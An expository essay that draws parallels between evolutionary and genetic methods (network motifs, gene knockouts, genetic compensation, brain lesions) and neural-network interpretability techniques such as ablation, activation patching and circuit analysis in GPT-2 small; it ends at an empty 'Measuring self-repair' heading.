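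Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg simulated such a process in 2006. The science journalist Carl Zimmer described their model in *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him* (2006). In the model, genes could lose binding sites, gain extra copies of them, or disappear, and the whole genome could duplicate. Nothing rewarded feed-forward loops. The wiring was random at first, but some genes gradually accumulated connections, and after about 100 generations loops appeared in large numbers. Cordero and Hogeweg concluded that selection on individual circuits isn't needed to explain why such circuits are abundant.

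Zimmer suggested that the flagella loop might be a spandrel. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space between an arch and the wall around it. It is a by-product of building the arch, though painters may later decorate it. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for biological traits that begin as side effects and may later become useful. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde applied it to network motifs in general in 2006.

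Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, argued in 2007 that much of a network's structure could come from mutation and random drift. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose a cell needs the chain X → Y → Z, and a direct link from X to Z makes no difference to its survival. If mutation creates the direct link at rate u and destroys it at rate v, the link will be present for a fraction

$$\frac{u}{u+v}$$

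of the time. With equal rates, half of all such chains would be feed-forward loops, though selection favours none of them. According to *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks by Fluctuating Selection and Intrinsic Constraints*, Lynch's analysis left out gene duplication and deletion, which also shape a network.

Duplication seems to matter more in yeast than in *E. coli*. *Horizontal gene transfer and the evolution of transcriptional regulation in Escherichia coli* estimates that only 5 to 8% of the bacterium's regulatory interactions arose by duplication within its own lineage, although this share should rise as more interactions are mapped. Yeast's ancestor duplicated its whole genome around 100 million years ago, which helps researchers date its motifs. From this evidence, *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* (Ward and Thornton, 2007) concludes that yeast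 motifs formed through both duplicated regulators and rewiring favoured by selection.

### Do species keep their motifs?

If motifs matter for survival, related species should tend to keep them. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola, 2005) compared baker's yeast with four other yeasts. It gave each three-gene pattern a fragility score from 0 to 4, the number of other species that had some but not all of its genes. The scores of the 481 motif instances did not differ significantly from those of all 9,962 three-gene patterns (P = 0.35).

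This is weaker evidence against selection than it sounds. The score measures whether the genes survive together, not whether they still regulate one another. A species could keep all three genes of a loop, lose every connection between them, and still count as having conserved it. A poorly conserved circuit can also be useful, because a circuit that helps one species cope with a new environment wouldn't necessarily help its relatives. Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, found that the yeast patterns most closely associated with particular external conditions consisted mainly of recently evolved genes.

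Mazurie and colleagues make a better argument. They reviewed five well-studied yeast pathways and found that motifs didn't carry out the main steps of signal processing in any of them. The drug-resistance pathway contains eight feed-forward loops, all with the regulators PDR1 and PDR3. But PDR1 barely regulates PDR3, the two respond to different signals, and they don't cooperate at their targets, so the loops can't work as filters. PDR1 and PDR3 seem to be diverged copies of one gene. If so, the loops are left over from gene duplication. In the pathway for making the amino acid methionine, three proteins always act together as one complex. The network map shows them as three separate regulators, so it contains loops that don't exist in the cell.

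Five pathways is a small sample, and Mazurie and colleagues accept that more examples could change the conclusion. Even so, a motif count includes loops like these along with the arabinose loop, and nothing in the map distinguishes them.

### Separating adaptive loops from accidental ones

Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, avoided a single verdict on all loops. They used a newer map of the bacterium, with 232 feed-forward loops, and looked at the middle gene Y in each. If Y has n_in regulators and n_out targets, it could take part in at most n_in × n_out loops. They called the share of these that actually exist Y's "FFLness":

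$$F = \frac{\text{loops found}}{n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}}$$

In randomised networks, F is about 0.08, so a regulator with 3 incoming connections and 40 outgoing ones would be in about ten loops by chance. Hubs, defined as regulators with at least ten targets, had values of F not far above this level. Chance or, for one pair of hubs, gene duplication could explain 73 of the 119 loops in which X and Y are both hubs. But a few pairs shared far more targets than expected, including FlhDC and FliA, which control the flagella genes.

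Regulators with fewer than five targets had much higher values of F. These regulators were the Y in 74 loops, often with CRP as X. In 34 of the loops, the target lies next to Y on the chromosome, which suggests that these loops could have formed by accident. Neighbouring bacterial genes often point away from each other and share the control DNA between them. A single new binding site for CRP in that stretch can put both genes under CRP's control and complete a loop.

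The other 40 loops have targets elsewhere on the chromosome. Duplication could explain 15 of them under generous assumptions. In 20 of the remaining 25, X is CRP, and the distant targets have functions closely related to those of the nearby ones. For example, the same pair of regulators controls the bacterium's two kinds of arabinose transporter, which are encoded in different places. Camas and Poyatos consider such groups of loops adaptive because the loops keep the cell from making machinery for a sugar it doesn't need.

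That benefit comes from combining two signals and doesn't depend on a 20-minute delay. Selection could have favoured the AND gate, with the filter as a side effect. Camas and Poyatos also warn that selection could have preserved every link in a loop without acting on the loop as a unit.

Alon's group measured the arabinose, galactose and flagella loops, and there is a good case that each of these is an adaptation. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about the typical loop between two hubs, which may have no function as a loop.

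Selection can also favour some loops because they are easy to evolve. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, calculated how likely each type of feed-forward loop is to perform each possible function. A type's abundance in nature correlated well with how sharply peaked its probabilities were.

### What makes networks modular

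A module is a group of nodes with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. Kashtan and Alon (2005) looked for conditions that produce modules, using circuits that evolved on a computer. The circuits consisted of simple logic gates, and one goal was to compute

$$(x \;\mathrm{XOR}\; y)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(z \;\mathrm{XOR}\; w)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal fixed, evolution tended to produce tangled circuits that worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a version with OR in place of AND. Both goals require the same two XOR calculations, and the circuits evolved a separate module for each. They also evolved network motifs. When the goal stopped changing, the modules decayed.

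These conditions are demanding, because the goals have to keep changing while sharing the same subproblems. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) obtained modules with a fixed goal. Their networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. Selection for performance alone mostly produced networks without clear modules. When selection also favoured fewer connections, many networks developed separate parts for the two halves, even though modularity itself was not rewarded. These networks also adapted faster to new tasks.

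Standard language model training does not penalize the number of connections. It often includes a mild penalty on large weights, but this rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so researchers who want sparse wiring, as in weight-sparse transformers, have to impose it. The training text resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals in one respect, because predicting very different passages requires some of the same subtasks, such as making verbs agree. However, each training step averages over many passages, so training never switches from one goal to another. Neither experiment gives a firm reason to expect that a language model will be modular.

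### Structure left over from training

Evolution and training both adjust a circuit's parts according to how well the whole performs, as Frank points out. But ordinary training doesn't duplicate neurons, so explanations based on gene duplication don't apply to trained networks. Features of a circuit can still be by-products of the starting weights, the architecture or an early stage of training. These sources are much easier to study than evolutionary history because researchers can record every weight and activation throughout training, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out.

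The simplest check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders also give plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, a result cited in a paper on training dynamics by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Position*). A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the input text rather than anything learned in training.

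Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the position paper, made the broader argument in a 2023 essay, *Interpretability Creationism*. She compared researchers who study only the finished model to biologists who explain an animal's anatomy without considering evolution. Such researchers may assume that every structure they find serves the finished model, although some could be leftovers like the human appendix. Saphra recommended checking when a structure appears during training and whether the behaviour it supposedly explains appears at the same time.

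Class-selective neurons are the best example so far. Such a neuron in an image classifier responds strongly to one class, such as one breed of dog, and weakly to everything else, so these neurons seemed a promising place to start interpreting a network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested their importance by adding a term to training that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. In another, reducing it raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

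In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Saphra, explained why the neurons exist anyway. In the image classifier ResNet-50, class-selective neurons appeared within the first few passes through the training data and then became much rarer, though some remained. Removing them early in training substantially harmed the network. Suppressing selectivity from the start also harmed the final network, while suppressing it later had little effect. An ablation of the finished network would therefore correctly show that it hardly needed these neurons, but not that they had helped it learn.

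Training history can also support a claim about function. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, form abruptly early in training, just as the model gets better at using information from earlier in its prompt, but this is only a correlation in time. Biderman and colleagues describe a stronger test by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models suddenly develop internal structure that follows the grammar of a sentence, and then become much better at grammar. By changing when this structure formed, Chen and colleagues confirmed that it led to the improvement. Evolutionary biologists can rarely run this kind of test, because it requires repeating a history with the timing of one event changed.

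### Do different networks learn the same circuits?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits, which became known as the universality hypothesis. If it holds, researchers who have worked out a circuit in one model can use it to help understand the next, rather than starting again with each model.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality in small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, for example to work out the result of shuffling five objects in one way and then in another. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the result of doing one shuffle after the other. Each group has a short list of basic representations like this. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks all used representations from the list, but which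 ones they learned, and in what order, depended on the random starting weights. They took this as evidence for a weak form of universality and against a strong one. Stander and colleagues soon disputed their account of the mechanism, concluding from networks trained on the same kind of task that the networks relied on the group's subgroups instead.

Even addition can have more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit p. The networks placed each number a on a circle at an angle θ_a = 2πka/p, for several whole numbers k. Some networks then used what Zhong and colleagues called the Clock algorithm. They multiplied coordinates to add the angles:

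$$\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)$$

Others used the Pizza algorithm, which adds the two points themselves:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction of the sum gives the answer, but its length depends on the difference between the two numbers. If the numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the sum is close to zero and contains little usable information. A Pizza network compensates by using other values of k, for which the same two numbers aren't opposite. Researchers can tell a Pizza circuit from a Clock circuit by checking whether the strength of its output depends on a − b, which happens only in the Pizza circuit.

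Both kinds of network solved the task and arranged the numbers in similar circles, so a researcher who had seen only the circles could easily have concluded that the networks were identical. But they used different algorithms, and small changes in the architecture or starting weights could switch a network from one to the other. Some networks ran several circuits in parallel.

In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the two algorithms are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which combines several approximate answers to narrow down the correct number. Both descriptions can be true, because the networks process a pair of points differently but combine evidence across values of k in the same way. Whether a circuit is universal therefore depends on the level of description, and a researcher who doesn't specify the level can make almost any two networks look the same or different.

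In yeast, the same loop recurs with unrelated genes in each position. Language models can similarly keep a mechanism while the components that carry it out change. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues report that the high-level mechanisms in that study were consistent across sizes and stages of training, but the components changed considerably. They also cite Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the attention heads most responsible for telling apart a word's meanings sat in different layers depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The position paper concludes that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one training run.

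Some apparent differences between models may come from the researchers' tools. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and found that the autoencoders can learn different features. A study that compares learned features across two models therefore needs to measure, as a baseline, how much the features differ between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

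Recurrence also doesn't prove that a feature is useful. Class-selective neurons appear in many image classifiers, because networks with similar architectures and data can share by-products as well as useful features. The same objection applies to Conant and Wagner's argument from convergence.

High-level mechanisms don't always agree across training runs either. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular behaviours on inputs unlike the training data. Two models can therefore give the same answers on familiar inputs but use different mechanisms and give different answers on unusual inputs. A circuit found in one training run may be a poor guide to how a model from another run will behave in untested situations.

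## Gene knockouts and brain lesions

Deleting a part tests its importance more directly than tracing its history does. Geneticists delete genes, and neuroscientists destroy or silence pieces of the brain. Both have found that the result can depend on how they remove the part and how long they wait before measuring.

### What a deletion shows

If a system fails without a part, the part is necessary under the conditions of the test. The failure doesn't show what the part does, which is usually what researchers want to know. Yeast cells that stop growing after a gene deletion may be unable to copy their DNA or to build their membranes, and the dish looks the same either way. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they disabled the transistors of a microprocessor one at a time, even though engineers fully understood the device.

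If a system keeps working after a part is removed, the result is even harder to interpret. The part may be useless, something else may be doing the same job, or the part may matter only under other conditions. *E. coli*, for example, needs its lactose genes only when there is lactose to digest.

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it produces the behaviour, provided that everything downstream works. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas of the primate brain that are each sufficient but not necessary for starting an eye movement. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuitry that moves the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers a quick eye movement. Permanent damage to one causes only temporary deficits, but damage to both causes lasting deficits, so the animal needs at least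 one of them. A researcher who removed one area at a time and waited for the animals to recover could easily conclude that neither was involved in eye movements.

The two areas work like the inputs of an OR gate, where either input is enough to produce the output. An AND gate requires both inputs. Single deletions therefore easily reveal the inputs of AND gates but tend to miss those of OR gates.

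### Deleting every yeast gene

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. In *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) deleted 5,916 of them one at a time, or 96.5% of those they tried. They replaced each gene with a marker flanked by two short DNA sequences that served as a barcode for that strain. They could then grow thousands of strains together in one flask and measure how quickly each barcode became rarer. The more a strain needed its missing gene, the faster its barcode declined.

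Only 1,105 of the genes, or 18.7%, were essential for growth in a rich medium with plenty of glucose. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. So roughly two thirds of the deletions had no obvious effect on growth.

Part of the reason is that a rich medium supplies much of what a cell would otherwise have to make. When Giaever and colleagues left out the amino acid lysine, threonine or tryptophan, all the known genes for making the missing one mattered for growth. The screen also found ten genes that nobody had known to be necessary for optimal growth on galactose, even though the way yeast digests galactose is among the best-studied pathways in biology. Knockouts can affect traits other than growth as well. Under the microscope, 673 of 4,401 strains had an abnormal shape or size.

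The most extensive search for hidden effects came six years later, when Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran 1,144 growth tests on the deletion strains with different chemicals and environmental stresses. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports a measurable effect on growth for 97% of the deletions. Having a measurable effect is a much weaker property than being essential, and a search this large needs a strict threshold for counting an effect. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per test, a gene that did nothing would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,144 independent tests. Even so, the fraction of genes that seem dispensable clearly depends on how many conditions researchers try.

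The collection also shows how hard it is to delete exactly one thing. One of the ten new galactose genes overlaps the control region of a neighbouring gene that yeast needs in order to use galactose, so the deletion had probably damaged that gene too. Another gene, apparently necessary in very concentrated sugar solutions, overlaps a well-known stress gene. Every strain also carried several other deletions, which left it unable to make a few nutrients. *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection* points out that this ruled out tests on truly minimal medium, and it used a repaired collection to test 4,772 deletions in 28 combinations of carbon and nitrogen sources.

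The collection left out some of the clearest cases of redundancy. The genes for the main pumps that move sodium out of the cell have near-identical copies, which one would expect to act as backups, and the automated procedure couldn't design a deletion that would remove only one of them.

Giaever and colleagues also checked whether a cell needs the genes it turns up when conditions change. A gene's activity in a given condition was a very poor guide to whether the cell needed it there. In galactose, fewer than 7% of the genes that became significantly more active were necessary for optimal growth. The figure was 3% in alkaline medium, 0.88% in high salt and 0.34% in concentrated sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. Many necessary genes also didn't change their activity. Giaever and colleagues called the low percentages quite surprising and suggested duplicated genes as part of the explanation.

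### Deleting genes two at a time

To find backups, geneticists delete two genes together. They measure each strain's fitness f, its growth relative to normal cells, and compare the double mutant with what the two single mutants predict. If the deletions act independently, their effects should multiply. Epistasis is the departure from that prediction:

$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a \cdot f_b$$

Suppose one deletion reduces fitness to 0.9 and another to 0.8. The double mutant's predicted fitness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If its actual fitness is only 0.3, then ε = 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42, so losing both genes is much worse than their separate effects suggest. In the extreme case, two genes can fully replace each other and the cell needs at least one of them. Both single mutants then have a fitness of 1, the double mutant dies, and ε is −1. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality.

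Epistasis can also be positive. If two proteins work only as a pair, removing the second does no further harm once the first is gone. If each single mutant and the double mutant all have a fitness of 0.8, ε is 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.8) = +0.16.

The multiplication rule is a kind of null model, and choosing another rule can reverse the sign of ε. If two deletions each halve fitness and the double mutant has a fitness of 0.2, multiplying gives an expected fitness of 0.25, so ε is slightly negative. Adding the two losses gives an expected fitness of zero, so ε is positive.

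Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested about 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast's genes. Yeast can't grow without its essential genes, so for those they mostly used altered versions that fail as the temperature rises, and grew the cells at a temperature where the gene still partly worked. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, roughly 4% of the double mutants tested. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

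A gene's full list of interactions, its interaction profile, was more informative than any single interaction. Genes whose proteins work together tend to interact with the same partners, so Costanzo and colleagues could map the cell's organisation from growth measurements alone, by calculating how strongly the profiles of different genes correlate. Above a correlation of 0.4, the genes fell into small clusters that matched protein complexes or pathways. Between 0.2 and 0.4, these clusters merged into broader processes, such as copying DNA. Still weaker correlations grouped genes by the cell compartment where they act.

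A gene's interaction profile is much better evidence of what the gene does than the effect of a single deletion. If an unknown gene has nearly the same profile as the parts of a known complex, it probably works with them. But this inference depends on earlier research into what the known genes do, and it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Negative interactions were better evidence than positive ones, which often reflected general effects on the cell, such as slower division or trouble disposing of damaged proteins.

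Measuring growth reduces everything that happens in a cell to one number. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes a study that instead measured the activity of many genes in mutants lacking one or two of 150 regulatory enzymes. The most common result was "mixed epistasis", in which different sets of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. Two enzymes can therefore back each other up in one function but not in another.

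Deleting genes in pairs can also miss redundancy. If three genes can all do the same job, deleting any two may have no effect. Six thousand genes form about 18 million pairs but 36 billion groups of three, far too many to test. Redundancy like this is one reason that researchers who build minimal genomes can't remove every gene that looks dispensable on its own.

### Zebrafish that make up for a missing gene

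In yeast, backups for a deleted gene usually exist before the deletion, while some animals also switch on a backup in response to the deletion. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces reports of this response back to 1969, but the response became a pressing practical problem once gene editing made mutant zebrafish easy to produce.

Until then, most zebrafish researchers had used knockdowns. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and builds the protein from that copy. For a knockdown, researchers inject the embryo with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that sticks to the RNA and temporarily blocks production of the protein but leaves the gene intact. When laboratories began making permanent mutants of the same genes, most didn't match the knockdowns and often looked healthy. Many biologists suspected that the morpholinos had been poisoning the embryos.

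Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues tested this with *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). Knockdown embryos had severe vessel defects. The mutants, which were missing four letters of the gene's DNA and made almost none of the protein, grew into fertile adults. Fewer than 5% had a brain haemorrhage as larvae, and otherwise their vessels looked normal.

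In the key experiment, Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the mutants. If the morpholino's side effects caused the defects, it should harm mutants as much as normal fish. It should do little to mutants if the defects came from losing the protein, since they had already lost it. The team crossed carriers of the mutation, injected all the offspring, and picked out embryos by appearance before checking their genes.

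| Copies of *egfl7* | Expected share of offspring | Defects after 1 ng | Defects after 0.5 ng | Normal after 0.5 ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 25% | 17 | 21 | 0 |
| One normal, one mutant | 50% | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Both mutant | 25% | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The mutants were largely immune to the morpholino. This showed that side effects caused few of the defects at these doses, and that the mutants weren't relying on leftover Egfl7 protein, since the morpholino would have removed that too. At 2 ng and above, a gene associated with morpholino side effects became more active, so the conclusion holds only for low doses. A second kind of knockdown, which stops the cell from reading the gene without changing its DNA, also caused vessel defects.

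Rossi and colleagues looked for what was replacing Egfl7 in the mutants. Among more than 6,000 proteins, they found only one, Emilin3a, whose level differed significantly between mutants and normal fish. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants but not significantly raised in the knockdowns. RNA measurements pointed to two more emilin genes. The emilins share an important section with Egfl7, and injecting emilin RNA into knockdown embryos restored circulation in a significant proportion of them. The emilins could therefore make up for much of the missing protein.

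El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that the destruction of faulty RNA triggers the compensation. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in the gene, and cells recognise and destroy RNA with this error. This increases the activity of genes with similar sequences, which are frequently relatives that can do a similar job. Injecting mutants with normal RNA for the missing protein didn't stop the compensation, so the protein's absence isn't the trigger.

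Several experiments support this account. Mutants whose faulty RNA remained stable didn't compensate, and compensation stopped when El-Brolosy and colleagues disabled a protein that cells use to destroy faulty RNA. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, which cells quickly break down, triggered compensation, but injecting a version that resists this breakdown did not. In three lines of mouse cells with different deleted genes, at least half of the genes with similar sequences became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. It is less clear how the destroyed RNA reaches those genes. El-Brolosy and colleagues propose that the proteins that destroy it move into the nucleus, perhaps guided by its fragments, and make matching stretches of DNA easier to read.

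They then removed the whole *egfl7* gene, so the fish made no RNA from it. These fish had pronounced vessel defects, and expression of their emilin genes increased only mildly. Two fish that lack the same protein can therefore look quite different, depending on how the gene was disabled.

The comparison showed that the healthy *egfl7* mutant was the misleading result. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports the same morpholino test on another blood vessel gene, and again the mutants were partly protected. But these results don't validate every old knockdown experiment. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* describes a gene whose knockdown causes severe defects but whose mutants are healthy, even though related genes are no more active than usual in those mutants. Compensation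 can also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human nerve cells early in their development but not later. According to the review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, mismatches between knockdowns and mutants still often come from side effects, so researchers need evidence of compensation before they can attribute a mismatch to it.

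### Sudden silencing and permanent damage in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar choice between destroying a brain area permanently and silencing it for minutes or hours with a drug or light. Sudden silencing usually has the larger effect. The standard explanation is that the brain learns to work around permanent damage but has no time to compensate for sudden silencing, which would make silencing the more trustworthy method. The zebrafish results seem to support this conclusion.

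In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found cases where this reasoning fails. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats can still do this after losing their motor cortex, an area involved in controlling movement. Yet when the researchers silenced a small part of it with the drug muscimol, the rats' performance collapsed. Stimulating the area with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill.

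According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, made the discovery by accident. He damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever as well as it had before the injections. It had not practised in between, so it couldn't have relearned the skill.

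To find out why, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. Birds without Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Birds whose Nif was silenced with a drug sang within about 20 minutes, but they produced unstructured sounds like those of birds that had lost HVC. This wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC, because injecting it closer to HVC had no effect on the song.

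Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's activity dropped immediately and its song pattern was badly distorted. The birds' songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity by the third. The pattern's timing recovered mostly overnight, while the birds weren't singing. In a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons that trigger one another, removing the input from Nif stalled the chain, and gradually making each neuron easier to excite restarted it. The model also correctly predicted that the birds' songs would temporarily slow down and break off early, although other mechanisms of recovery remain possible.

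So HVC can generate the song without any information from Nif, but suddenly losing Nif's input disrupts HVC. Otchy and colleagues call such an input permissive, whereas an instructive input supplies information or computation the behaviour needs. The same area can have both roles at different times. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task but can later perform it without one.

The comparison established what had gone wrong in the birds, because the recordings showed HVC being disturbed and then recovering. The evidence from the rats is weaker. The downstream disturbance is inferred from behaviour, because nobody has worked out which circuits produce the lever presses. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that researchers could have suspected such distant effects but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

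Some sudden disturbances do less damage. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC did not change the songs of four birds, although similar stimulation altered HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. The muscimol injections silenced Nif itself, and their effects lasted much longer.

The brain can also correct a disturbance while it is still preparing a movement. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence much of the premotor cortex on one side in mice that were about to move. This area holds the plan for a movement until the animal carries it out. The activity patterns specific to the coming movement quickly returned. This fast recovery is more like self-repair in language models, where later components offset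 an ablation within one forward pass, than like the slow recovery of HVC. The recovery doesn't show that the mice could plan without their premotor cortex, because one-sided silencing leaves the matching area in the other hemisphere working, as does removing one eye-movement area.

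## Ablation in trained networks

Interpretability researchers openly borrowed the knockout experiment from genetics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls removing an attention head loosely similar to a genetic knockout. But the rest of the network still receives some value in place of the head's output, and the researcher has to choose that value, which can reverse the experiment's conclusion.

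### What to put in place of a missing part

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other prompt. In activation patching, the researcher picks the other prompt deliberately and copies activity from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of saving one component's activity as the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substituting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

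To see how the choice matters, suppose a component outputs 11 when the answer should be "John" and 9 when it should be "Mary". A later neuron subtracts 10, and the model answers "John" if the result is positive and "Mary" if it is negative. On a "Mary" prompt, the options give these results:

| Replacement | Component's output | Result | What the component seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | −1 | – |
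| Zero | 0 | −10 | Weakens the right answer |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | Makes the whole decision |
| Resample from a "John" prompt | 11 | +1 | Makes the whole decision |
| Resample from another "Mary" prompt | 9 | −1 | Nothing |

Zero ablation goes wrong here because the later neuron is set up for values near 10, and zero is far from that. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activity, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds components that distinguish the two people but not components that respond to any political leader.

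Patching and zeroing can change the result in opposite directions. In the example, patching from the "John" prompt raises the result by 2, while zeroing lowers it by 9. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that, in a simplified model, the effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values on two prompts, the effect of deleting it depends on its value on one prompt, and neither effect bounds the other.

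### Single units in image networks

Before most of this work on language models, Morcos and colleagues deleted single units and combinations of units in image classifiers (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). They compared several networks, including some trained on data with different shares of wrong labels, and found that those that depended more on single units did worse on new images. However, a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to how much the network needed it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing class-selective units did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.

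Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes, though. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and an ablation makes it misclassify every example of only one, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

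Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zeroing activations gave noisy results. They averaged activations over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice.

To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value from a three-name sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination, and recomputed everything after that. With the output as the destination, a few late heads stood out. They then made those heads the destination and looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

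1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* and *induction heads* detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on *previous token heads* for this.
2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two *negative name mover heads* work against the answer, perhaps to limit the penalty for a confident mistake.

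Separate experiments support these roles. The name movers copied the names they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The signal from step 1 was mainly a position. Changing the position in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8%.

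If the model avoids repeated names, as this account proposes, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout *backup name mover heads*. Four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model. The other four vary, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

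### Measuring self-repair

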